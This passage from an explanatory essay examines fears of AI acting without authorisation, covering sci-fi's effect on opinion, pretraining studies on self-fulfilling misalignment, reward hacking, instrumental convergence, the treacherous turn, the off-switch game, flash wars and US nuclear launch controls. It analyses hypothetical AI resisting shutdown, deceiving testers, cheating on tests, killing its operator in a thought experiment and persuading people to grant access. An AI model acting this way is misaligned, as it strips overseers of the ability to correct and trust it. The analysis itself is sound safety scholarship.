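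The order required companies to tell the government about safety tests on their most powerful models. It listed the ability to evade human control among the dangers such models might pose, which resembles the Entity more closely than anything in NSDD-145 resembles WOPR. But researchers and AI companies had been discussing that danger for years, so the film isn't needed to explain why the order included it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

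### What surveys and experiments can measure

In *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter used a survey experiment to try to measure how science fiction affects ordinary Americans' views of autonomous weapons, or "killer robots". They asked people which films about frightening armed machines they had seen and what they thought of autonomous weapons. Some participants read references to popular culture before answering the questions about weapons.

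People who had seen more of these films were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and the link was stronger among those who had just read the references. Young and Carpenter call this a "sci-fi geek" effect. It fits the "yes and no" in the paper's subtitle, since a reminder of *The Terminator* has the most effect on people who already know the film well.

The finding about reminders deserves more confidence than the finding about long-term viewing. The researchers could randomly assign people to read the references, which lets them estimate the effect of a reminder, but they couldn't randomly assign people to spend years watching films about robots. People who choose those films may differ from others in age, sex, politics or interest in technology, and any of these might also affect their view of weapons. The experiment also can't show whether a reminder still has an effect a month later,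 when someone writes to a senator or votes.

Opposition to autonomous weapons is related to, but distinct from, the fear that AI will act without authorisation. These weapons mostly act on delegated authority, and someone can oppose them without believing that they will ever disobey, as many people seem to. When the polling company Ipsos surveyed 28 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots around the start of 2021, about three in five people opposed such weapons. Roughly two-thirds of the opponents gave as a reason that machines should not be allowed to kill, an objection that applies even if the weapon works as intended. The poll came before chatbots were in common use, so opinion may well have shifted since then.

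For *"Scary Robots"* (2019), Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,078 people in the United Kingdom and gave them short versions of eight common narratives about AI, four hopeful and four fearful. The idea that AI would become more powerful than humans was among the best known, behind those about automation. Respondents were more excited than concerned about only two of the eight, that AI will make life easier and that it will extend life, so even some of the narratives meant as hopeful worried them.

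A quarter of the sample thought that AI meant robots, while 42% could give a plausible definition. The survey can't show that films caused this confusion, because it measured how people reacted to a narrative at one moment and had no comparison group that had never come across the stories. The respondents might have got their idea of robots from films, from newspapers that illustrate articles about AI with a metal skull, or from actual robots. They also felt that they had no control over how AI develops and pointed to the power of companies and governments, a belief people can form without seeing films about AI.

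The research indicates that stories like these are familiar and associated with worry, and that a reminder of them can strengthen the opinions of people who know them well. Neither study shows that fiction created the public's fear of AI, or how strong that fear would be without such stories.

### The quarrel over the Terminator

Many specialists are tired of pictures of the Terminator, and some think they draw attention to the wrong danger. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, made a version of this argument in *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), written with researchers at Cambridge. Popular stories in English tend towards extremes and give AI a human body, and the report warns that these portrayals could pull public debate and regulation away from the systems people actually have. People who expect a humanoid robot may not notice a program that ranks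 targets on a screen.

Some nuclear analysts make a similar complaint. They worry less about Skynet than about commanders who defer to a machine, as in *Artificial Escalation*. A government that fears Skynet can promise that a human will always make the decision, and believe it has solved the problem, without asking how much that human will rely on the machine.

Others object that the imagery discredits the subject. At Reagan's meeting, for example, lawmakers hid smiles at a serious question about computer security because they recognised a film plot. The Terminator also makes it easier for an official to avoid a question about AI and nuclear weapons by calling it science fiction.

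The defenders reply that people ignored the sober warning. Ware had published it sixteen years before *WarGames* and had spent much of that time advising the government. David Kirby, who studies science in cinema, calls the way scientists who advise on films can frighten the public into taking a problem seriously "the *WarGames* effect". He compares such a film to the Ghost of Christmas Future, because it shows a terrible outcome that people can still prevent. His other examples include the 1998 films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, whose advisers wanted to reduce the "giggle factor" around asteroid impacts. Kirby believes the films did so.

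This defence relies on successes, and nobody keeps a list of the frightening films that presidents watched and soon forgot. Even when a story does influence policy, it can lead people to consider a bad remedy as easily as a real risk. New America describes how a group of science-fiction writers and aerospace professionals helped to inspire Reagan's missile shield, on which the government spent billions of dollars with very little to show for it.

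The *WarGames* record suggests that both camps overestimate how much the films affect what people do next. The film got the President's attention, as its defenders would expect. The policy that followed dealt with hackers because Latham and the NSA had been worrying about them for years and had a proposal ready. If the officials with a draft ready had been worrying about automation in the silos, the same screening might have led to a directive on that. Policy on unauthorised action by machines probably depends less on whether the public pictures the Terminator than on whether someone in the government has a better plan ready when a president asks.

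### Stories as training data

Stories about rogue machines may now influence machines as well as people, because developers train language models on huge collections of internet text, including decades of writing about treacherous computers. The first and longest stage of training, called pretraining, teaches a model to predict how a text continues. If most texts about AI systems show them lying to their makers or resisting being switched off, a model given the role of an AI assistant may continue the pattern. Researchers call this **self-fulfilling misalignment**, where "misaligned" means pursuing something other than what the developers intend.

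Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) describe their study, *Alignment Pretraining*, as the first controlled test of the idea. They trained four versions of a small language model from scratch, varying only the text about AI. One version learned from ordinary web text. For another, they used a list of blocked terms to filter out about 9% of the documents, removing most discussion of AI, including evil machines from fiction such as HAL 9000. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus invented documents, roughly 1% of the total, about AI systems facing high-stakes choices. The systems behaved badly in one set of documents and well in the other.

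The researchers then gave each model short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned but useful to a system seeking power or survival. In one scenario, the model has to design its own successor and can secretly make it loyal to itself. Of the 4,174 scenarios, 2,671 came from articles and other online sources, and the invented documents covered similar situations. The other 1,503 came from textbooks, and the researchers wrote no documents for those, to see whether the effect spread to situations the models had not read about.

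| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing the discussion of AI lowered the rate by 14 percentage points on one set of questions and 18 on the other. This is the most direct evidence that ordinary writing about AI makes a model somewhat worse. Adding good examples had a much larger effect, which carried over to the textbook questions.

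With the bad examples, the model chose the misaligned option 51% of the time. Each question had two options, so a model that picked at random would score about the same, and the model did not acquire a general preference for misaligned options. On the textbook questions, the extra bad documents made no difference.

Commercial models also go through post-training, in which developers teach them to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still made the misaligned choice 34% of the time, against 9% for the one trained on documents about well-behaved AI. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that a model may need to have seen bad behaviour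 before training can steer it away from it. But when they added the documents about bad behaviour only late in pretraining, some of the harm lasted through post-training.

None of this isolates the effect of fiction. The blocked terms caught news and technical writing about AI as well as novels, and the invented documents included research papers, lectures and news articles along with science-fiction passages and film plots. Safety researchers' papers on how an AI system might deceive its makers could matter as much as stories about Skynet, and *Alignment Pretraining* can't show which has more effect.

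Answering multiple-choice questions is also very different from controlling missiles. The models were far smaller than the leading commercial systems, with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They could not use tools or carry out a plan, so the study measured which action they favoured in a sentence or two of text. The researchers trained each version only once because of the cost, and their post-training was simpler than what large companies use. They warn against concluding that good examples in pretraining are enough to make a system safe.

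Larger-scale work also suggests that descriptions can change behaviour. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises an experiment on reward hacking by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In reward hacking, a model learns to cheat on the tests that score it. Models that learned to cheat also began to misbehave in unrelated ways. Ordinary safety training fixed this in chat-like conversations but not when the models worked as agents. The wider misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers added documents that broke the association between cheating on a test and being bad. These documents seem to have changed what the models learned from cheating.

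Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, has suggested that the problem could get much worse once models begin to think of themselves as superhuman AI, because stories about such AI are darker. Nobody has tested this. Even if he is right, deleting the stories may not be the best response. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, adding good examples worked far better than removing discussion of AI, and many of those examples showed an AI system considering a harmful action and deciding against it.

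## Arguments that a capable system might act on its own conclusions

Since 1960, researchers have given reasons why a machine might act without authorisation even if it had learned nothing from stories about Skynet. People may write down a goal that differs from the one they have in mind, and the machine may pursue what they wrote. A machine with almost any goal may have a reason to stop people from interrupting it. Governments that fear being slower than their rivals may also let machines decide whether to attack, and a machine could then start a war without disobeying anyone.

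Some of these arguments depend on premises that are plausible for a power grid but doubtful for a missile force.

### Victory on points

The oldest argument comes from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the belief that a machine can do only what people have put into it, and that people can therefore always step in. His counterexample was a draughts program that studied past games and adjusted how much weight it gave to factors such as the number of pieces gained. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could clearly beat the person who had programmed it.

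Wiener thought it "quite in the cards" that learning machines would one day control the button in a nuclear war. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A learning machine needs experience to learn from.
2. Nobody can give it enough experience of nuclear war, because that many wars would probably leave nobody alive. Its makers must train it on war games, whose rules define victory.
3. The machine finds policies that win under those rules, including some its makers did not foresee.
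4. The rules may not match what the country actually wants.
5. The machine may therefore choose a policy that wins the game and destroys the country.

Suppose a war game gives a side one point for each enemy missile it destroys, subtracts one for each missile it loses, and doesn't count damage to cities. A surprise attack could then score very well even if the enemy's reply killed half the population. A machine could choose this attack without hating people or wanting to survive. WOPR in *WarGames*, which learns from simulated wars and can't tell them from real ones, is close to the machine that Wiener described 23 years earlier.

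Norbert Wiener compared automatic machines to the magic in old stories, which grants a wish exactly as worded. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. The owner of a bottle factory who programs it for maximum output could likewise go bankrupt, with a vast stock that nobody will buy.

The bottle factory's owner could switch it off if he noticed the problem in time, but Wiener pointed out that people need information as well as a switch. He compared them to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand because he can't sense his body's position. If a machine acts faster than its operators can follow, they may not learn that they should have stopped it until it has finished. Some actions, missile launches especially, are too fast and irrevocable for people to interfere. In such cases,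 Wiener concluded, people had better be "quite sure" that the machine has the purpose they really want.

The premise about experience still holds. Armies can simulate far more than they could in 1960, but they have no record of a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed countries to check the simulations against. The gap between what a system is scored on and what people want is also familiar from reward hacking, the cheating on tests that MacDiarmid and colleagues studied, where much less is at stake.

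The argument looks weaker in one respect for language models, because they are trained on an enormous amount of text about what people want, whereas the draughts program had only its score to go on. A language model would probably predict correctly that a government does not want to win a war by losing its population. But such predictions help only if training has also made the system act on them, and developers still train systems largely by scoring what they do.

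As with Colossus, it is hard to say whether such a launch would be unauthorised. Nobody in the government would agree that the instructions allowed national suicide, but the machine would have followed the only instructions it had.

### Reasons to resist interruption

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present "unless explicitly counteracted". His favourite example was a chess-playing robot. He explained in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) that a robot plays no more games once someone turns it off, so any action that lets this happen has a very low value by the robot's own measure.

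The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and called it the **instrumental convergence thesis**. It holds that some intermediate aims improve the chances of achieving almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These aims include self-preservation, keeping the same final goals, and acquiring resources. He paired it with the **orthogonality thesis**, which holds that a system's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal might be. If that is right, a very intelligent system need not have decent aims. Bostrom repeated both theses in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

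Applied to an off switch, the argument has these steps:

1. The system chooses actions by how far it expects them to advance its goal.
2. The goal extends into the future, and the system will achieve more of it by continuing to run with the same goal.
3. The system can predict that people may switch it off or change its goal, and it can do something to prevent this.
4. Nothing in its goal counts heavily enough against preventing it.
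5. The system therefore has a reason to prevent it.

The fourth premise is the easiest for engineers to change. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, described a chess robot that kills a roboticist who keeps trying to unplug it, because its goal gives murder no negative value. He proposed building systems with cooperative goals and surrounding them with laws and enforcement, as societies do with people.

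Bostrom added several qualifications. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. Most people feel no urge to file tax returns, but do so to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other aims. Software that can copy itself may also have little reason to preserve a particular copy, and more reason to make sure that something continues to pursue its goal. And even if we know a system's intermediate aims, we can't predict what it will do to achieve them.

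The evidence for the thesis is mostly reasoning about idealised agents. *AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's paper, finds strong support for the claim that a generic AI system *could* end up with these drives, but concludes that more assumptions are needed to show that it very likely *would*. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to work out what rational agents would tend to do if their desires were picked at random. He found a bias towards preserving those desires, as Bostrom had conjectured, and another towards choices that leave less to chance. This only partly supports the thesis, since a bias can be slight. Developers also don't pick goals at random, which could make matters better or worse.

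Omohundro's argument applies less directly to weapons, because a system can have a reason to resist interruption without having a reason to launch missiles. A nuclear war would wreck the power stations and chip factories that an AI system depends on, so for most goals self-preservation is a reason not to start one. The exceptions are a system that can maintain itself without people, like Skynet once it has its own factories, and a system whose goal a launch would satisfy immediately, such as one that must keep its missiles from being destroyed on the ground. The argument better explains why a system might disable a control, copy itself or hide what it is doing. Explaining a launch also requires something like a badly written goal.

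*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz, 2017) sets out the argument of Bostrom's book as premises and a conclusion. Besides the two theses about goals, the argument depends on the premise that a superintelligence has the means to bring any resources on Earth, including people, under its control. Someone could accept everything Bostrom wrote about motives and still reject that premise.

The book also contains an argument about testing, reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. A weak AI system may cooperate because doing so serves its goal, then stop once it is strong enough to succeed without cooperating. Bostrom calls this the **treacherous turn**. It doesn't require a long deception. A system told to make a project's sponsor happy might do so for years by giving useful answers and earning money, then pursue the same goal by putting electrodes into the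 pleasure centres of his brain once it is able to.

If this can happen, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how a system will behave with more power. The engineers in Hogan's novel learn a lot from attacking Spartacus because it fights back. If it had waited instead, it would have passed the test and the engineers would have connected it to the world.

Good and bad behaviour are both consistent with the treacherous turn, so no record of safe operation could refute it. It may still be true, but researchers need other evidence, such as whether a system misbehaves when given what looks like a real chance to do so.

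### The drone that killed its operator

At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a story that seemed to confirm these arguments. According to the society's account, he described a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, while a human operator gave the final yes or no. The drone earned points for destroying sites. Sometimes the operator said no and the drone lost points, so it killed the operator. The trainers then penalised it for killing the operator, and it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to control it.

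The story spread around the world within days, usually as a report of a real test. The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military, which the Air Force had never carried out. He added that nobody would need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

The story is a very good illustration. The Air Force in the story wants the drone to destroy only the sites its operator approves, but it awards points for destroying sites, so the drone pursues the points, as in Wiener's war game. The operator's refusals then prevent the drone from scoring, which gives it the reason to resist that Omohundro described. The penalty for killing the operator discourages one way of silencing him but doesn't remove the drone's reason to silence him.

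The story is also inconsistent. If the drone needed the operator's approval to fire, it could not have fired at him without his approval. The approval must have been an instruction that the drone could ignore and still fire. A designer could instead make the weapon physically depend on a signal from the operator. The drone would then have to forge the signal or trick him into sending it, which is much harder than firing a missile it already controls. A simulated drone can also learn only what the simulator allows, so someone would have had to program the operator and the tower as things it could destroy.

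### When it pays to ask a human

The drone treats its operator as an obstacle because its score doesn't depend on what he wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines what would happen if a machine's goal were to do what is best for a human, but it was unsure what that was.

In their game, a robot is considering an action. It can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, which has a value of zero, or tell the human what it proposes to do and wait for the human to allow the action or switch it off. The human knows the action's value to them, *U*, but the robot knows only how likely the different values are. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates this by having Nature choose *U* from a probability distribution.

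A rational human allows the action if *U* is positive and stops it if *U* is negative. The robot therefore expects the following values:

- acting at once: E[*U*], the average value of the action
- switching itself off: 0
- waiting: E[max(*U*, 0)], the average with every bad outcome replaced by zero

Waiting for the human to decide can't be worse than acting immediately or switching itself off, because the human blocks the action if it is bad and allows it if it is good. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the robot gets information about whether the action is good from the human's decision, without giving anything up.

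Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, and standing down is worth 0. Deferring to a perfectly informed human is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. The robot gains 5 by asking instead of acting at once, because the human prevents an expected loss of 0.1 × 50 = 5.

The original game has no penalty for waiting, but in a missile attack waiting could do great harm. If waiting lowers the payoff by *c* whatever the human decides, deferring is worth 9 − *c*, and the robot does better by acting at once when *c* is more than 5. If delay does harm only when the action was right, as when an attack turns out to be real, the threshold rises slightly, to about 5.6.

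This result is uncomfortable because the robot in the example has the goal its makers wanted and calculates correctly, yet it still acts without asking for authorisation once it estimates that waiting would do enough harm. A government that wants a human decision every time therefore can't rely on the system having good motives and has to build it so that it is unable to act alone.

People also make mistakes, especially when they are frightened and short of time. Suppose the human gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 9(1 − *e*) − 5*e*, or 9 − 14*e*. If waiting loses nothing, deferring remains better than acting at once until the human is wrong about 36% of the time. Delay quickly reduces this wide margin. If the human is wrong 20% of the time, deferring is worth 6.2, and a loss of only 2.2 from waiting cancels its advantage.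 A human who approves everything, as in the case of ratified advice, leaves the robot with 4, the same as if it had never asked.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled human error differently, with people making more mistakes when less is at stake. Their example of someone a machine should not defer to is a toddler alone in a self-driving car, who should not have an off switch. A system that rated a panicking president's judgement as no better than the toddler's would conclude that it should not defer to him either.

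The robot's confidence matters as much as the human's competence. In the table, the action is always worth +10 if it turns out well and −50 if it turns out badly, and only the robot's estimate of the risk changes.

| Chance of a bad outcome, by the robot's estimate | Acting at once | Asking a perfectly informed human | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| 1% | 9.4 | 9.9 | 0.5 |
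| 0% | 10 | 10 | 0 |

A robot that is certain its action is right gains nothing by asking a human first, since it expects the human to agree. Any delay or risk of human error then makes asking worse than acting. Suppose an action is worth 10 if it goes well and −50 if it goes badly, and waiting for a human to check it reduces the value by 1. A robot that is certain of success values acting at 10 and asking at 9, so it acts. If the real risk of a bad outcome is 10%, acting is worth 4 on average and asking is worth 8, because the human would block the harmful action. The robot's error about the risk also leads it to see no value in the check.

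Uncertainty makes a system easier to correct, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much of it makes the system ineffective. The loss in effectiveness is greater when the system has more actions to choose from, and an agent that balances a power grid has thousands. The researchers' game covers only one decision, with the human as the only source of information. If the robot could get that information elsewhere, it might have a reason to disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

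The game's most important assumption is that the robot's goal is the human's good. The chess robot and Hamilton's drone have no such goal, so uncertainty about what people want would not make them defer. The game describes a system that would accept an off switch, but not how to train one or check that the training has succeeded.

### Racing to hand over the decision

Governments could also give machines the authority to start a war because each is afraid of falling behind. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, contains a well-known version of this argument:

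1. Each government believes that forces which decide faster have an advantage.
2. AI systems can decide faster than people.
3. Each government is therefore under pressure to hand over more decisions, even if all of them would prefer people to keep control.
4. Once several governments have done so, their systems respond to one another faster than people can step in.
5. A single error could therefore set off a spiral of attacks and counter-attacks before anyone can stop it.

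Hendrycks and colleagues call this a **flash war**, after the stock-market flash crash of 2010, in which trading programs reacted to one another. Cities hit in a flash war would not recover as quickly as the market did.

A flash war can start even if every system works as its government intended. Each system responds to an apparent attack that is actually another system's response. This combines delegated authority with false input. The governments approved how their own systems would respond, but not the war that results. Rivals are unlikely to test their weapons together, so they might not discover the danger in advance.

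There is some evidence of the pressure. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe an American strategy for linking the armed forces in which AI sorts and analyses incoming information to speed up commanders' decisions, though this is still far from replacing the commanders. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that competition encourages countries to skimp on safety testing, and that greater reliance on AI for warning and response could remove the moments of human judgement that have kept past crises from escalating.

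For nuclear weapons, the premise that speed gives an advantage is doubtful. A country with missile submarines that an enemy can't find is able to retaliate hours or days after an attack, so it has little to gain from a machine that answers in seconds and a great deal to lose if the machine is wrong. Speed matters more to a country that could lose all its weapons in a first strike. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes a similar point, that automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Several governments have given assurances that seem to rule out such automation, but it is less clear that every nuclear power would keep to that limit.

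The same paper acknowledges that delegation to AI could make decisions more rational. It might, since software doesn't panic or get tired, which is also why the president in *Colossus* hands over his missiles. But a flash war could happen even if two systems each respond sensibly to the information they have. If each correctly predicts that the other is about to fire, they could still destroy both countries.

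The stock market comparison fits best for weapons that resemble trading programs, such as drones, air defences and cyberattacks, where a government might approve thousands of quick, small actions in advance. A flash war between these systems could later become nuclear through the decisions of leaders who have only minutes to understand what is happening.

### Do current systems have goals?

One objection to the argument about interruption is that today's AI systems may not have stable goals, and a system without them has no consistent reason to prevent people from switching it off. A chess robot ranks every future by the number of games it wins, but a language model has no such ranking written into it, and its apparent aims can change with the wording of a request. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, a small change to the training text greatly reduced a model's misaligned choices, which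 makes those choices look more like a habit than a fixed purpose.

Omohundro argued in 2008 that inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will keep driving in circles, and rivals can exploit him. Omohundro therefore expected that a system able to improve itself would tend to remove its inconsistencies and come to behave like an agent with a single clear goal. Bostrom was more cautious, arguing that an agent loses little by keeping its inconsistencies if it doesn't expect to meet anyone who will exploit them, and that removing them takes effort. So there is some pressure towards consistency, but it may be weak, and it applies mainly to systems that can rewrite themselves.

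A better reply is that the danger doesn't require a permanent goal. Developers train agents to complete tasks, and shutting an agent down midway prevents it from finishing. An aim that lasts an hour can give the agent a reason to get round an obstacle during that hour. Real agents have already exceeded their instructions during ordinary computer work. Wiener's argument requires even less, because a badly scored policy can be disastrous even in a machine that doesn't represent the possibility of being switched off.

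Instability is also a poor safety feature in a weapon, because its owners can't predict what an unstable system would do in a crisis it has never met. Models in simulated command have sometimes escalated in ways that researchers found hard to predict. A system without fixed aims is less likely to carry out a patient plan to seize a missile force, so the objection weakens the argument that a system might attempt a takeover much more than the argument that it might take a single bad action through a connection people have already supplied.

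### Keeping the machine disconnected

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a capable AI system need not be a powerful one. By power they mean the ability to change its surroundings, and they argue that people can decide how much of it to give a system. They recommend familiar engineering methods, such as giving a system no more access than its task requires and installing circuit breakers that trip when something goes wrong. On this view, people can make a missile force safe from an AI system by keeping it away from the launch controls, without first solving the problem of its motives.

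Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that people would let a machine that follows instructions absurdly literally make important decisions. A robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, but its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it. They argue that systems have to work well on small tasks before people trust them with large ones, and that a system without common sense would fail early.

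This is a strong objection, particularly for nuclear weapons. Launches are so rare that governments lose little by refusing to connect an AI system to the missiles. People who believe a takeover is possible reply that a system might get connected anyway, in one of three ways.

A capable system might break into equipment it has not been authorised to control. Omohundro warned that an intelligent system would treat any barrier between it and its goal as a problem to solve. That is a reason to expect attempts, but whether they succeed would depend on the barrier. Even a very intelligent program has no route into equipment that has no link to any network it can reach. Real military networks are rarely that isolated, since people have to update software, carry files and repair equipment.

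A system might persuade someone to connect it, as Skynet in effect does with General Brewster in *Terminator 3*. A real system could mislead an engineer about what a connection is for, or make an honest and convincing case that the connection would save lives. A government can guard against this by requiring several people to approve the connection, preferably people who don't all get their information from the same system.

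Or people might widen its access little by little because it keeps doing well. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* describes a process in which early systems cause accidents, better ones cause fewer, and people reasonably infer that smarter AI is safer. The treacherous turn is relevant here to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about early failures, because a system that behaves well while the stakes are low passes all the small tests. They regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on during training and use. But owners could misjudge even an honest system. As Wiener saw, no one can rehearse a real nuclear war, so a good record in exercises is weak evidence of how the system would act in one.

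Gradual delegation is the most convincing of these replies because it doesn't require the machine to have extraordinary abilities. Even on this account, though, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the outcome depends on human choices, because people can decline to hand over access. Competition makes declining harder, but not impossible. It is harder still on a power grid, because an agent that can't operate any equipment is much less useful to the people who bought it.

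### Short of extinction

People often treat these arguments as being about whether AI could kill everyone. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND, an American research organisation, examined three ways AI might try to do so: nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate alteration of the climate. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for a scenario that would disprove this.

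The researchers thought nuclear war was unlikely to cause human extinction. Even if an AI system gained control of the world's nuclear weapons and used them, some people would probably survive the blasts, fallout and cooling of the climate, because humans are so numerous and widely spread. The researchers could not rule out extinction by the other two routes, but thought it would be very hard to bring about. An AI system would need the objective of causing extinction, control of key physical systems, and the ability to keep running without human maintenance and to persuade or deceive people to avoid detection.

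This usefully corrects films in which one launch order wipes out humanity, but it offers very little reassurance about the launch itself. A nuclear war that fell short of extinction could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and many more through famine. An unauthorised launch would also require far less than the conditions the RAND researchers list, because the system would not need to have killing people as a goal or to outlast the people who maintain it.

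## How the use of nuclear weapons is authorised and physically controlled

To cause the launch of an American nuclear missile, a machine would have to get past the president, a command centre, several launch crews and a set of coded locks, or get those people to launch it. The outline of this system is public, thanks to official documents, retired commanders and a few scholars. Most of the detail is not public, so outsiders can describe the safeguards much better than they can test them. Hays (2026) notes in *On the Precipice* that the Defense Department classifies even the rules it uses to certify the equipment.

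### From a heat plume to a turned key

Much of the planning for a nuclear strike happens years before any warning. The president sets out what nuclear weapons should achieve if deterrence fails, military planners turn this guidance into strike options, and lawyers check the options against the law of armed conflict. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes the resulting "black book", which planners shortened after President Carter complained that it was too dense for quick decisions. Planners can prepare a new option during a crisis, but only a small one, because a strike with hundreds of weapons takes too long to design. Nobody may carry out any of these options until the president chooses it.

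A decision to launch under attack begins with satellites, whose infrared sensors detect the heat of a large rocket engine almost at once and send the data to ground stations. The stations process the data and pass it to NORAD, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces. Nearly all of this is automatic. About ten minutes after an intercontinental missile takes off, ground radars may detect it as well. The warning system compares the two kinds of data because heat sensors and radars work on different physical principles, so a fault that causes a false reading in one is unlikely to affect the other.

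People then judge whether the attack is real. Warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM tell their commanders how confident they are, and officers bring more senior people into a conference call as the evidence grows. If the attack looked massive and came without warning, they would probably connect the president immediately, perhaps before the radar data had arrived. A former Joint Staff official told Knight-Boyle that confidence in a warning can be very high but that there is "almost no such thing as absolute certainty".

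The president hears an assessment and a list of options, usually from STRATCOM's commander. The president can ask for advice but does not need anyone's agreement to order the use of nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service says that neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Service expects legal doubts to lead to discussion and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

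If the president decides to strike, he has to prove who he is. A military aide always near him carries the "football", a briefcase with the black book and communications equipment. The president reads out a code from a plastic card, the "biscuit", and officers in the command centre check it. The code confirms his identity but doesn't unlock any weapon, and the check doesn't cover his state of mind or whether he has been told the truth.

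The command centre then prepares an emergency action message, reportedly about 150 characters long. It contains the chosen plan, the launch time, codes that show the order is genuine, and codes that unlock the missiles and warheads. Officers can send it within about a minute, over several radio and satellite links at once, including very low frequencies that reach submerged submarines.

Launch crews open a locked safe and compare the codes in the launch order with those on a sealed card inside. In the missile fields, five crews of two officers each share control of 50 missiles. Each crew enters the plan number, unlocks the missiles and, at the set time, turns its keys together. The missiles launch if two of the five crews do this. A submarine launch reportedly requires four officers. Missiles in silos can launch about two minutes after the order arrives, and submarine missiles after about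 fifteen. Unlike bombers, missiles can't be called back after launch.

| Step | What machines do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Detect the launch and estimate where the missile is heading | Monitor the equipment |
| Assessment | Combine data from satellites and radars | Judge whether the attack is real |
| Decision | Connect the conference | The president picks an option, or waits |
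| Authentication | Generate the daily codes | The president reads out a code and officers check it |
| Order | Encrypt and transmit the message | Officers prepare it |
| Launch | Aim the missiles | Crews check the codes and turn the keys |
| Flight | Guide the missile and arm the warhead | Nothing, because no one can recall it |

According to public accounts, no computer has command access from warning to launch. The weak point is how little time people have to respond. A missile from Russia takes around 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast might take 15. If sending the order takes one minute and the fastest launch another two, that leaves 27 or 12 minutes to detect the attack, assess it, reach the president and hear his decision. The missiles also need time to clear their silos, which reduces this further. Analysts estimate that the president would have less than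 ten minutes to decide.

There is no such pressure when a president calls the command centre without an attack under way. Knight-Boyle's interviewees say officers would then ask what was happening and bring in other officials.

### Always and never

Nuclear planners want weapons that always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise. Officials call the first requirement positive control and the second negative control, and almost any measure that strengthens one weakens the other. For example, a lock that stops a rogue officer from using a weapon may also stop an officer who is following orders but has lost the code.

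The vote among missile crews is a compromise between preventing unauthorised launches and ensuring that valid orders are carried out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of five crews has a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning its keys without a valid order, and a 1 in 10 chance of failing to turn them after a valid one, perhaps because an enemy has destroyed its bunker. If the crews act independently, the chance of each kind of failure depends heavily on how many votes a launch requires.

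| Crews required | Chance of a launch without an order | Chance that a real order fails |
|---|---|---|
| One | About 1 in 200 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Two | About 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 2,200 |
| All five | Practically zero | About 41% |

Two votes seem a sensible choice, but six of the ten officers could refuse and the missiles would still launch. The calculation also treats the crews' mistakes as independent. That is reasonable for a rogue officer but not for a false order with valid codes, because all five crews would receive it together and have the same good reason to obey.

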